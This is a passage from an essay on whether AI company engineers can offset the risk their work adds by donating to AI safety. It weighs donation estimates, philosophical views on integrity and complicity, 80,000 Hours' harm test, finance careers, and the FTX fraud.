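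Several adjustments raise the required donation. The engineer would have given $20,000 anyway, so the $46,000 offset has to come on top of that, for a total of $66,000, or 12% of pay. If the gift arrives after the field has grown fourfold, it does about a quarter as much good, which raises the offset from $46,000 to about $180,000. Berkey argues that offsets are cheap only because so many people who should buy them don't, and that conscientious people should pay what offsets would cost if everybody bought them. If all 26,000 employees gave 10% of their pay, safety funding would rise from $1.85 billion to about $3.3 billion. Each dollar would then do a little over half as much good, so each engineer would have to give nearly twice as much.

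Anthropic's donation match may reduce what the engineer pays to offset the harm, because other shareholders pay for half of a new employee's matched gift. But it is odd to call a gift partly funded by others a way of making up for one's own harm. A leading researcher responsible for 9 hours of acceleration a year, rather than 13 minutes, would have to give about $10 million a year on the figures in the middle row.

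### Ten percent, all of it, or no figure

The LessWrong discussion began with a pledge in which safety staff at AI companies would promise not to do capabilities work. One participant suggested a different pledge, in which employees would give a fixed share of their pay to AI safety to offset any harm from their work, and asked what that share should be.

One answer was about 100% on average, with wide variation. The reasoning was that a unit of safety work does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that money is a poor way to buy safety work. On the figures above, 100% is right if an extra year is worth as much as a gift of about $22 billion, 12 times the grants expected in 2026, which seems high but not absurd.

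The engineer could also pay an equally good colleague to leave capabilities work, which gives a figure without judging what safety research is worth. The company would partly replace the colleague, just as it would have partly replaced the engineer, so the colleague's leaving should roughly cancel the effect of the engineer's staying. This would cost no more than the colleague's pay, so 100% of the engineer's pay should be enough. It might cost much less, since a colleague who wanted to do safety research might accept a grant of $200,000, or 36% of the engineer's pay. Barry and Cullity would object that this is the same as paying Ned to stay at home. The method also couldn't work for everyone, because half of the staff would have to leave to offset the other half's work.

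The participant who asked the question preferred 10% from everyone, a figure based on spending rather than on an estimate of the harm. They thought that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and that a universal 10% pledge would force the ratio towards 10 to 1. The pledge would fall well short of that because AI companies spend most of their money on chips, data centres and electricity, not staff. Ten percent of $14 billion in pay is $1.4 billion, against $100 billion in total spending, a ratio of about 70 to 1. Adding existing grants brings the ratio to about 30 to 1, or about 180 to 1 if total spending is $600 billion.

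If companies spend $100 billion a year, bringing the ratio of their spending to safety funding down to 10 to 1 would take $10 billion a year for safety. Existing grants would cover $1.85 billion, and staff would have to give about 57% of their pay to cover the rest. The starting ratio is also uncertain, since EA Crux Project puts it at between 100 and 150 to 1, while Manifund's total for 2026 implies about 54 to 1 at $100 billion. None of these figures includes what companies spend on their own safety teams. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts that at 5–8% of costs for Anthropic and 1–3% for its competitors. If that is even roughly right, this spending could easily exceed everything that a 10% pledge would raise.

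A pledge might do better if it covered equity gains as well as yearly pay. Anthropic's staff have already pledged about $28 billion in shares at December prices. That is twice the estimated yearly pay of staff at all three companies, though most of the equity gains belong to people who joined early.

Others in the discussion thought no figure was possible, because some harms can't be priced in dollars and some kinds of help don't cancel some kinds of harm. This is too pessimistic about extinction risk, because the harm and the help both change the same probability. The objection is more convincing for other effects of AI, such as power passing to a few companies, which a grant to a safety group may not affect.

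### When the donor is wrong about safety

Another participant complained that someone who joins an AI company to do safety work and then gives to AI safety is doubling down rather than offsetting anything. If the person is wrong about what makes AI safer, the same mistake will undermine both the job and the donations. For example, a donor who funded more work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique, might have sped up AI and added to the harm. A pledge to support "safety causes" doesn't prevent this.

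It can be reasonable to make the same bet with both a job and a gift. If both do good on average, it doesn't matter for the total whether they succeed or fail together. But people tend to overrate a bet they have already made, which leads them to overestimate the good done by both. An engineer can reduce this risk by giving to work that would still be useful if the company's critics are right, such as independent testing of AI models or research on how governments could slow development. Better still, the engineer could let one of those critics pick the recipients.

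Offsets may also encourage people to do more harm. Amanda Askell, a philosopher quoted in Alexander's 2017 essay, warns that it would be terrible to live in a society where people behaved immorally and then paid for it. She also thinks someone who gets used to offsetting will usually do much less good than someone who tries to behave as well as possible. A commenter on Alexander's earlier post compared people who offset to hostage-takers, who threaten to do harm to get credit for making up for it.

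There is not much evidence about how often this happens. The effect of a donation probably depends on what the person would have done otherwise. If an engineer already works at an AI company and doesn't intend to leave, a $46,000 gift is a benefit with no added harm. If the chance to offset persuades the engineer to take the job, the gift comes with added harm, and underestimating the break-even share makes the world worse. An offset pledge is therefore safer for people already in these jobs than as a recruiting tool. It also does little to help them stand up to their employer, which is some people's reason for suggesting that they give away high pay instead of keeping it.

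### Why not give where it does the most good?

Many effective altruists think that offsetting wrongly focuses on the donor instead of the victims. If malaria nets are the best use of $46,000, they would buy nets, whatever the donor's job. Orri Stefansson, a philosopher who criticises carbon offsets, asks why people who can afford them don't spend the money on something that does more good.

*Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that people owe something to those they put at risk, which gives them a stronger reason to reduce that risk than to help strangers more efficiently. Barry and Cullity add that people who do something dangerous for fun can't excuse it by giving the money it would take to make it safe to other good causes. An engineer who endangers everyone for a salary is in a similar position, so donations to malaria charities are a weak excuse for work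 on AI capabilities, even if they save more lives per dollar than reducing the risk would.

For a donor who thinks AI is the most urgent danger, the best gift and the best offset are usually the same, but how much to give depends on the goal. Someone offsetting harm may stop at $46,000, which cancels the 13 minutes, while someone trying to do the most good would keep giving for as long as they could afford to. The break-even figure could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so stopping there would be reckless even for someone who only wanted to do no harm.

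## Can the job be wrong even if it does more good than harm?

George has finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that refusing won't stop the research, because a rival would take the post and do the work with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

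In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who could slow weapons research by taking a job that would otherwise go to someone more zealous. Williams thought that taking the job would be wrong. An engineer who fears AI has a weaker case than George for accepting a job in the field. George would slow the weapons down, whereas each year of the engineer's work would bring dangerous AI about 13 minutes closer, even allowing for replacements, and the engineer would try to make up for it with donations. Williams's argument suggests that the engineer might have good reason to refuse even if the donations did more good than the work did harm.

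### The integrity objection

Consequentialists hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. On this view, what George must do can depend on other people's plans. He has to make weapons if his rival is zealous, but not if his rival is lazy.

With most plans and tastes, Williams accepts that people should sometimes give way when doing so would be better overall. But some commitments are what a person's life is about, and opposing chemical weapons might be one of them for George. Telling him to drop that commitment because a more zealous chemist would otherwise take the job cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity in the literal sense.

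Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to let the rest go if Jim shoots one himself, and the villagers beg Jim to accept. Williams supposes that Jim probably should, though he objects to treating the answer as obvious. He considers the difference between the villagers standing in front of Jim and possible victims who are in the future or somewhere else. He also asks how far an objection to killing is really an objection to people being killed.

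The engineer's case partly resembles Jim's and partly George's. People usually oppose building dangerous AI because it might kill people, so their objection seems to disappear if the job lowers that risk overall. But nobody is begging the engineer to take the job, and Jim knows that nineteen people will live, while the engineer is guessing that the job will lower the risk.

### MacAskill's replies

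MacAskill answers the harm objection and the integrity objection separately. On harm, he argues that many controversial careers are unlike killing one patient to save five, because the harm is a side effect. In *Doing Harm Through Law*, he gives the example of a corporate lawyer who helps drug companies stop the sale of cheap generic medicines and donates much of the pay. The lawyer wants the money, not the harm to poor patients, and would happily earn as much some other way.

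If the lawyer does less harm than a replacement would, MacAskill compares the job to diverting a runaway train from five people towards one. If the lawyer does as much harm or more, he compares it to bombing a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Such a bombing can be right, but only when the benefit is much larger than the harm, so killing 100 civilians to save 101 others would be wrong.

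MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects to working for harmful organisations has to explain why Schindler was right. They can do so fairly easily, because Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly, so the German army got fewer munitions than it would have from someone else. If he had run them as well as he could and sent the profits to a refugee charity abroad, which is closer to the engineer's plan, far fewer people would admire him.

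On integrity, MacAskill points out that many young people have no deep commitment against the careers they are considering. This is true of an engineer who thinks speeding up AI is harmless, but not of one who fears it. MacAskill also argues that some commitments rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such work usually makes climate change worse. But if working there and donating would reduce emissions, the campaigner's deeper commitment to limiting climate change is a reason to take the job. Friedrich Engels hated his work at a family firm but used the pay to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

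But Engels's work did almost nothing to hold back communism. A closer parallel would be an Engels who worked for the secret police, tracking down communists, and paid Marx's rent from his wages. That might still have helped communism overall, but it would be much harder to call it integrity. MacAskill's reply works for people whose deepest commitment is to an outcome, such as humanity surviving, but not for people whose commitment is partly about their own conduct, such as never helping to build a weapon. Williams thinks those commitments matter too.

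### What makes someone complicit?

If AI causes a catastrophe, thousands of people will have helped build that AI. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that other people, or a group, commit. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does together if they intend to play a part in it, regardless of how much difference they make, as *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains. Each airman who helped to firebomb Dresden in 1945 could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him, but in Kutz's view he is still accountable for the bombing.

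Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that people can be complicit in a wrong only if they causally contribute to it. On this view, both the principals, who commit the wrong, and their accomplices make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so by affecting what the principals do.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also think complicity requires a contribution. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or ought to know, that they are contributing and that it is wrong, even if they don't want the wrong to happen. According to a review of the book, a contribution is worse the more essential and central it is, the closer it comes to the wrong, and the harder it is to reverse.

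Under all three accounts, people can be complicit only in a wrong. If a company is right to build frontier AI, nobody is complicit by working there. Critics think building it is wrong because it exposes everyone alive to a risk of extinction without their agreement. The rest of this comparison assumes they are right.

### Three employees of one company

On Kutz's account, the capabilities researcher is clearly complicit because training a better model is a shared project and the researcher means to help with it. Planning to donate the pay doesn't change that, just as an airman over Dresden who sent his wages to orphans would still have taken part in the raid. The salesperson is also complicit if they see their work as helping the company build stronger models. A salesperson who thinks only about selling software is a less clear case.

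The safety researcher is the hardest to judge. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* raises the similar puzzle of whether a reporter travelling with a military unit in Iraq is part of the group when the unit kills a civilian. A safety researcher who checks models for danger and can object to a release is rather like the reporter, while one whose methods make the next model easier to train and sell is more like a member of the unit. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* suggests asking whether a professional role depends on the organisation's principles. The role of a researcher who trains larger models depends on the company's belief that it should build them, whereas an outside body could employ people to test models even if it thought nobody should build them.

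Gardner's test depends on cause and effect. The capabilities researcher helps make the dangerous system directly, so they look more like a principal than an accomplice. The salesperson is an accomplice, because the revenue only matters once the company spends it on chips and researchers use those chips. The safety researcher may also contribute indirectly, by making products easier to sell, but may prevent more harm than this causes.

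For Lepora and Goodin, the amount of blame depends on several things at once. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes their account as a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and know what they are doing. George's money troubles might reduce his responsibility, but an offer of $550,000 a year is unlikely to reduce anyone's. Staff at a frontier AI company also can't easily claim they didn't know about the risk, because their own chief executives write about it.

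Suppose every employee scores 1 for responsibility, and the wrong scores 10 for badness. Each person's contribution is the number of minutes by which they speed up AI in a year, divided by 100. The earlier averages were 33 minutes for an ordinary researcher and 7 for a salesperson, and 2 is a guess for a safety researcher. The scores for shared purpose are invented.

| Employee | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
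|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher who only wants money to donate | 0.33 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Capabilities researcher who wants the company to win the race | 0.33 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Salesperson who wants the company to win the race | 0.07 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Safety researcher who wants the race to stop | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 |

The reluctant researcher gets a little less blame than the keen salesperson, despite speeding up AI nearly five times as much. But a score of 0 for shared purpose may be too generous, since bonuses and equity give even a reluctant researcher a reason to want the model to succeed. In their summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin say that people who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. If training the model is itself the wrong, this applies to the researchers who train it, and the low score doesn't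 excuse them.

The job may still be the right choice overall. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong is always wrong in itself, but can still be the right thing to do if there is no other way to achieve some greater good. An engineer who could donate as much from a less harmful job can't use that defence.

### 80,000 Hours' test

80,000 Hours has a more practical test for harmful jobs, which starts by sorting them into four situations. The same engineer could be in any of the four, depending on what is true about AI.

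| Situation | Should you take the job? | When an AI engineer is in it |
|---|---|---|
| The work does more harm than the donations do good | No | An extra year to prepare for AI is worth far more than gifts can buy |
| The donations do more good, but the harm breaks a moral rule | No | The gifts outweigh the work, but nobody may put everyone at risk without their consent |
| The donations do more good, and the harm is permissible | Maybe | The gifts outweigh the work, and the risk is an acceptable side effect |
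| The work isn't harmful | Maybe | Faster AI is good overall, or the company makes the world safer by staying ahead |

"Maybe" means that something better might be available. The second and third situations are hard to tell apart because weighing the good against the harm gives the same result in both.

80,000 Hours gives five reasons for caution even when a harmful job seems to do more good than harm. The job may violate people's rights. It may have hidden harms, such as damage to the reputation of everyone who shares the person's cause. The benefits are probably smaller than they look, because people who compare many plans and pick the one with the highest estimate tend to pick one they have overestimated. Other moral views might be right, and the people who hold them may not want to cooperate with someone who ignores them. Finally, there is often a similar job that does less harm.

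Williams was suspicious of arguments from hidden harms. He noticed that philosophers who care only about outcomes tend to accept very doubtful claims about distant effects when those claims lead to a respectable answer. If taking the weapons job really is best for everyone, George's guilt is irrational by their own standards and shouldn't count for much, and hardly anyone will copy him. AI engineers are more likely to be copied, because the people who worry about AI risk are a small community who read each other's explanations for taking such jobs. The collapse of FTX also showed that one donor can seriously damage a whole movement's reputation. So the hidden harms are real, but nobody has measured them for AI jobs, and they aren't the main reason to think George should refuse.

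### How much more good than harm?

80,000 Hours' rough impression of the philosophical literature is that many people would allow a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times larger. People who care mostly about outcomes might accept 10 times, and people who put more weight on moral rules might want over 1,000. These figures assume the sizes of the harm and the benefit are certain, so an uncertain case needs a larger margin. When the harm is a side effect, benefits perhaps 2 to 5 times larger may be enough. The ratio can also be lower when the people affected have consented.

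An AI engineer's ratio is the extra money given to AI safety divided by the break-even gift, the amount that would cancel the harm of the work. If a year of work speeds up AI by 13 minutes, the break-even gift for that year is $46,000, $247,000 or $544,000 when an extra year of preparation is worth as much as a gift of $1.85 billion, $10 billion or $22 billion, respectively. The table doesn't count the $20,000 a year the engineer would have given anyway. The last row spreads the early Anthropic employee's $8 million, including the company's match, over four years.

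| Extra gift per year | Break-even $46,000 | Break-even $247,000 | Break-even $544,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $255,000 (half of a $550,000 salary) | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $530,000 (all of it) | 11.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| $2 million (early employee) | 43 | 8 | 3.7 |

Nobody in the table has a ratio near 100. The engineer who gives half reaches 2 only if an extra year is worth about $5 billion or less, and 5 only if it is worth about $2 billion or less, which is probably too low a value. The engineer who gives everything, which nobody with living expenses can do, just passes 10 in the most favourable case. The early employee's ratio is much higher, but people choosing now can't get those terms. If the money arrives after the field has grown fourfold, all of these ratios fall to about a quarter.

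A donor who expects a ratio of 5 could therefore defend the job only by showing that the risk is a side effect and that a low threshold is enough even for people who haven't consented. A donor who expects a ratio of 1 can't defend it by this test.

### Is the risk a side effect?

A common way to tell whether a harm is a means or a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still work without it. If AI turned out to be safe, the engineer would still get paid and could still donate, so by this test the danger is a side effect. If a surgeon takes one patient's organs to save five others, the harm is a means, because the plan doesn't work unless that patient dies.

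But the engineer does intend to speed up AI, because the company pays for that, and believes that faster progress leaves the world less time to prepare. The bomber wants to destroy the factory and can wish that the houses next to it were empty, but the engineer can't really wish for the model to get stronger without bringing dangerous systems closer, because getting stronger models sooner is what brings those systems closer.

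The two cases also differ in how far people can limit the harm. 80,000 Hours says that civilian casualties can be justified in a just war if the military tries to avoid them, for example by bombing at night when the workers have gone home. An engineer who tried to limit how much the work speeds up AI would have to do the job badly. The same bomb also endangers civilians and destroys the factory, whereas the engineer does the harm first and donates later, and might lose interest in donating or leave before the shares vest. A binding pledge reduces that risk.

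A bomber pilot also acts for a state that is at war, accountable to its citizens and bound by the laws of war. A pilot who privately decided that bombing a factory would save lives on balance wouldn't have the same defence, even if they were right. The engineer is more like that second pilot, unless a government has decided that the risk is worth taking.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

Winning money from a friend at poker is fine because the friend chose to play, and patients accept that a doctor may make mistakes. Staff and investors at an AI company have also accepted some risk, but they are a tiny fraction of the 8 billion people who would die if humanity went extinct.

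Some people inside the companies agree that this is a problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and says no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway.

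The public *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by several employees of the leading companies, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith hadn't signed because he first wanted to work out what kind of public support it makes sense to require. Ordinary elections are one answer, but few voters have ever had a clear choice about how fast AI companies should go, and people in most countries can't vote where those companies work.

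MacAskill's petrochemical example suggests a different kind of consent. If an engineer's donations outweigh the harm of the work, everyone would have a reason to agree to the job if asked. This is a strong reply, but their agreement would depend on accepting the engineer's estimate of the risk, and many wouldn't. A critic of AI safety research might think the donations will achieve nothing. Someone with an incurable disease might welcome faster AI progress and object to the donations.

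80,000 Hours also asks whether one group is exploiting another. The engineer and the shareholders get most of the money, while people with no shares and no say bear most of the risk. Giving away half the salary narrows this gap, but it doesn't give the others a say. When the ratio of good to harm is below 100 to 1, 80,000 Hours says it's probably best not to take the job if there is either a lack of consent or signs of exploitation, though it adds that this depends on the situation.

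### Is refusing self-indulgent?

Defenders of earning to give can reply, as Glover did, that refusing a job that would make everyone safer puts a person's own moral purity ahead of other people's lives.

Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism*, argues that supporting institutions that cause suffering can still do the most good. Even democracy probably causes some suffering, and the alternatives are worse. This is a reply to critics who assume that anyone complicit in a flawed system must do net harm, but not to those who accept that the job does net good and still think it wrong. Chappell also argues that helping people through donations is as good as helping them in person, and that it would be self-indulgent to prefer helping in person if it meant doing less good. But this compares two ways of helping, and the dispute over the AI engineer's job is about doing harm. Chappell accepts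 that some directly harmful careers, such as being a hitman, may be off limits whatever people donate, and defends earning to give mainly in permissible jobs. An AI engineer still has to show that capabilities work is permissible.

Williams thinks that calling Jim or George squeamish isn't really an argument. To accept the label, they would have to treat their horror as just an unpleasant feeling, which would weigh little against nineteen lives. But George's horror expresses his belief that making weapons is wrong, so the label can only persuade someone who has already decided that the belief is false.

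Gardner has more sympathy with the accusation. In his example, kidnappers tell their victim to torture one innocent person to death, or they will torture a hundred. He leans towards the view that other people's wrongs matter to us as much as our own. On that view, an engineer who turns the job down and does nothing else about AI may also be an accomplice, for failing to prevent what others do. But Gardner adds that people are usually much better placed to prevent their own wrongs than anybody else's. This gives engineers a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on keeping their own hands clean, because they can be certain of stopping their own work on capabilities but have little control over whether the groups they fund will achieve anything.

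A different reply is that nobody has to take the job that does the most good. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry. Truman doesn't have to marry Stella just because it would delight her, her family and their friends, since the choice also decides what kind of life he will have. Cholbi thinks that people should avoid jobs that are wrong in themselves, including those that cause significant harm, and otherwise do their fair share to improve the world. People with more opportunities have a larger share. An engineer who turns down $550,000 a year would still have to do their share, but could do it by working on safety, volunteering, or donating from a smaller salary.

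### What each side has to give up

People who think the job is wrong even when it does net good have to accept that refusing it may leave everyone in more danger, including the people whose rights they want to protect. They also need to set a limit on their objection. If Jim may shoot one villager to save nineteen, or Schindler may make shells to save his workers, then enough good can justify taking part in a terrible wrong. Critics who allow this are arguing about how much good is needed to outweigh the harm, and someone who donates enough could meet that standard.

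People who defend the job have to either deny that it does serious harm or reject the ordinary view that doing harm is justified only by good that far outweighs it. Many defenders do the first, arguing that their company makes the world safer. Those who do the second have to accept that a private guess is enough to justify endangering everyone. Engineers with careful estimates could then act on them, but so could engineers with absurd ones, and neither group would find it easy to tell which kind of estimate they had.

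Most people aren't certain which side is right. Moral uncertainty means doubt about which moral view is true, as opposed to doubt about the facts. MacAskill defended taking it into account in his doctoral thesis, and one simple way to do so is to average how much extra weight each view gives to harm:

Ratio needed = (chance of view A × ratio A requires) + (chance of view B × ratio B requires)

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that only outcomes matter, so a ratio of benefit to harm just over 1 is enough, and 10% sure that benefits must be 100 times the harm. Weighting each view by the engineer's confidence in it, the ratio needed is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, about twice the engineer's best case of 5.5. If the stricter view requires a ratio of only 5 because the harm is a side effect, the ratio needed falls to 1.4, well below the best case. Deciding whether the harm is a side effect therefore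 matters more here than deciding exactly how confident to be that only outcomes matter.

A known weakness of this method is that very strict views can dominate the result. If an engineer gives a 1% chance to a view that requires 1,000 times as much good as harm, and 99% to the view that good only has to outweigh harm, the job must do about 11 times as much good as harm. Some people prefer to act on whichever moral view seems most likely. But then someone who was 51% sure that only outcomes matter would take a job that did barely more good than harm, despite a 49% chance that it was seriously wrong.

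80,000 Hours concludes that it is safest to avoid significantly harmful careers as long as other options allow someone to do a lot of good. If an extra year of preparation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, the engineer's work causes about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If the donations save 5.5 lives for each life lost, they save about 11,000 a year, so refusing the job gives up about 9,000 lives a year. If the ratio is 0.5, refusing saves about 1,000 lives a year. An engineer who believed the 5.5 estimate and cared only about outcomes should take the job. At the middle estimate, where the good and the harm are about equal, even a small doubt about whether only outcomes matter is enough reason to turn it down.

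## Are finance and ordinary technology jobs a safer way to earn the money?

An engineer who turns down a capabilities job can still earn to give in another field, and finance is the traditional choice. An honest trading job is probably a much safer way to raise money for AI safety than a job at a frontier AI company. Trading firms do put money into AI, but each employee contributes little to that. Jobs at chip makers and some small AI companies are harder to defend.

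### Fifty times more good than harm

80,000 Hours works through the case of someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The unit of measurement is the value of giving $1 to a random American. A dollar given to GiveDirectly, which hands cash to very poor people, is worth at least 20 of these units. Using a GiveWell review from 2016, 80,000 Hours assumes that the Against Malaria Foundation does four times as much good as that, or 80 units per dollar. Then

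$50,000 × 80 = $4 million

In lives, that is about seven a year.

By one rough estimate, finance workers cost the rest of the American economy about 30% of their salary. 80,000 Hours gives this as about $70,000 a year, though 30% of $200,000 is $60,000. A second rough estimate, for jobs that make a financial crisis more likely, is $42,000 a year. The good done by the donations is 57 times the first harm and 95 times the second. If one job did both kinds of harm in full, the ratio would be 36.

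None of these ratios reaches 80,000 Hours' 100-to-1 threshold, partly because they rest on the cautious assumption that a dollar is worth 20 units to GiveDirectly's recipients. Those recipients are about 100 times poorer than Americans, so a dollar might be worth 100 units to them, which would raise the first ratio to 286.

The ratios are rough, but the harm would have to be enormous to reverse the result. If the average finance worker did as much harm as $50,000 of malaria nets does good, the 6 million people in American finance would cause about 40 million deaths a year, or two-thirds of all deaths worldwide.

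### The mortgage sellers

Some finance jobs do much more harm than the average one. Brooke Allen, a Wall Street veteran, thought that people in mortgage securitisation, one of the most harmful parts of finance, could never make up for the damage they did. Suppose that the 2008 crisis cost Americans $10 trillion, which is near the high end of estimates, and that 100,000 people spent five years making and selling these products. That is $20 million of harm per person per year. Someone who earned $200,000 a year and gave all of it to malaria nets would do $16 million of good a year. The headcount is a guess, and regulators, rating agencies and other lenders share the blame, but Allen's claim is believable even though nets do so much good per dollar.

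People in such jobs may not notice the problem. The Uehiro Centre post that quotes Allen points out that donors can easily estimate how many lives their gifts save, but not how many their work damages. They also share responsibility for the harm with thousands of colleagues, so they feel less responsible for it. The post's other examples are weaker. For example, it claims that speculators raise food prices and cause hunger, but a commenter replies that economists since Adam Smith have argued the opposite.

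80,000 Hours separates jobs that deceive people from jobs that only take money from willing opponents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some people sold mortgages to borrowers who probably couldn't afford them if interest rates rose slightly, and didn't make the risk clear. Some used fraudulent income statements. Leading banks have paid over $100 billion in fines for such conduct. A hedge fund that beats other frequent traders makes them poorer, but they chose to trade and most understand the risks, much like poker players. Asset managers who charge fees and fail to beat the market waste their clients' money, but 80,000 Hours thinks this is acceptable if they don't deceive anyone. It sometimes recommends quantitative trading, which relies on mathematical models, but doesn't currently recommend investment banking.

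The poker comparison is a little generous to traders, since pension funds also trade in these markets and their members never chose to take part. But the members lose very little to any one trader, and nobody is lying to them.

### When the gifts go to AI safety

The finance case assumes donations go to malaria nets, but someone worried about AI would give to safety groups instead. If an extra year of preparation is worth as much as a $10 billion gift, then giving $50,000 does as much good as 2.6 more minutes of preparation. If an extra year also lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, the $50,000 saves 400 lives on average, compared with seven if it went to nets. By 80,000 Hours' conversion, the $70,000 of harm equals about an eighth of a life, so the ratio of good to harm rises from 57 to more than 3,000.

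That number is much less reliable than the one it replaces, because it depends on guesses about AI. For the finance worker, the main uncertainty is now whether the donation works.

But the finance worker's gift only has to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 65 billion to make up for an eighth of a life, while the capabilities engineer's has to lower it by 1 in 4 million, roughly 16,000 times as much. If safety groups achieve nothing, the finance worker has wasted some money, but the engineer has left everyone in more danger.

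### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to earn to give. He learned of the idea from MacAskill as a student and went to work at Jane Street. He founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the exchange FTX two years later. Before he was 30 he was worth more than $10 billion, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026).

Bankman-Fried illegally invested money that customers had deposited with FTX for trading, while giving large sums to politicians (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, the exchange turned out to be $8 billion short. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison for fraud.

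Customers were locked out of their accounts for well over a year. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reported that FTX's lawyers had told the court in early 2024 that repaying everyone in full was an "objective within reach" but not a guarantee. A rebound in cryptocurrency prices and FTX's shares in Anthropic helped. Those gains don't excuse taking the money, and customers missed the rebound because the repayment plan valued their accounts at November 2022 prices.

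The groups he funded suffered too. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for AI safety and similar work, resigned that November and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already hired people. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

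80,000 Hours now lists "committing fraud or stealing money while 'earning to give'" among the actions it rules out, and mentions the charges against Bankman-Fried. The rest of its advice needed less change because the organization already opposed significantly harmful careers.

### What the fraud shows

The calculation that favors finance can also seem to justify theft. On the figures above, every $125 given to AI safety saves a life. In 80,000 Hours' units, an $8 billion loss is as bad as about 14,000 deaths, so a safety gift of $1.75 million would seem to make up for it. Whether or not Bankman-Fried reasoned this way, anyone who believes a cause is this important can excuse almost any ordinary crime in the same way. That is a good reason to rule out fraud in advance instead of weighing it case by case.

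FTX also shows that the risk of harm depends on the donor's position. Bankman-Fried controlled both the exchange that held the customers' money and the trading firm that spent it. An employee at an established trading firm usually has managers, auditors and regulators watching, and rarely has sole control of anyone's deposits. Charities that rely on a single fortune can also all fail at once if it disappears, which is less likely when they have many salaried donors.

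Bankman-Fried's case alone can't show that earning to give makes people dishonest, or whether he would have behaved better if he had never heard of effective altruism. Many fraudsters have no interest in charity, and many donors, like Kaufman, have given away half their pay for years without committing fraud. To find out whether earning to give makes fraud more likely, someone would have to compare people who do it with similar people in the same jobs who don't, and nobody seems to have done this.

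### Do trading firms speed up AI?

For someone who fears AI, a trading firm's investments in AI may matter more than its trades. If an extra year of preparation lowers the risk of everyone dying by 1 percentage point, speeding up AI by one second causes about 2.5 expected deaths. Bringing dangerous AI forward by a twentieth of a second would then do as much harm as the $70,000 a year that a finance worker costs the economy.

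FTX did much more than that. In 2021 it put $500 million into Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees and no product. That was four times what Anthropic had raised in its first funding round, and Huxiu credits the money with supporting the company's early research. An investment that large and early probably mattered, though whether it made the world safer or more dangerous depends on which of the two Anthropic does.

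Jane Street bought its first stake in Anthropic in 2024 from the managers of FTX's bankruptcy, so the money went to FTX's creditors and not to Anthropic. The managers sold most of FTX's stake for $884 million, and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports from court documents that nearly $100 million of that came from Jane Street. Grigera Naón reports that Jane Street paid $1.34 billion, but this seems to be the total from all the buyers.

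Other investments put new money into AI. D. E. Shaw, another trading firm, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, according to its lawyers at Arnold & Porter (2026). In April, Jane Street agreed to spend about $6 billion on computing from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and bought $1 billion of its shares. CoreWeave (2026) says nine of the ten leading AI model companies are its customers.

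Jane Street has about 3,500 staff, so each employee's share of the $1 billion is about $286,000. Frontier AI companies spend roughly $100 billion a year on making AI more capable. If that buys one year of progress, $286,000 buys about 90 seconds. Most of the money would have come from someone else anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts roughly 300 investors in Anthropic and 230 in OpenAI, and few large funds want to miss out. If a tenth of the money would not have been invested otherwise, each employee is responsible for about 9 seconds of progress, which a gift of about $3,000 to AI safety would cancel.

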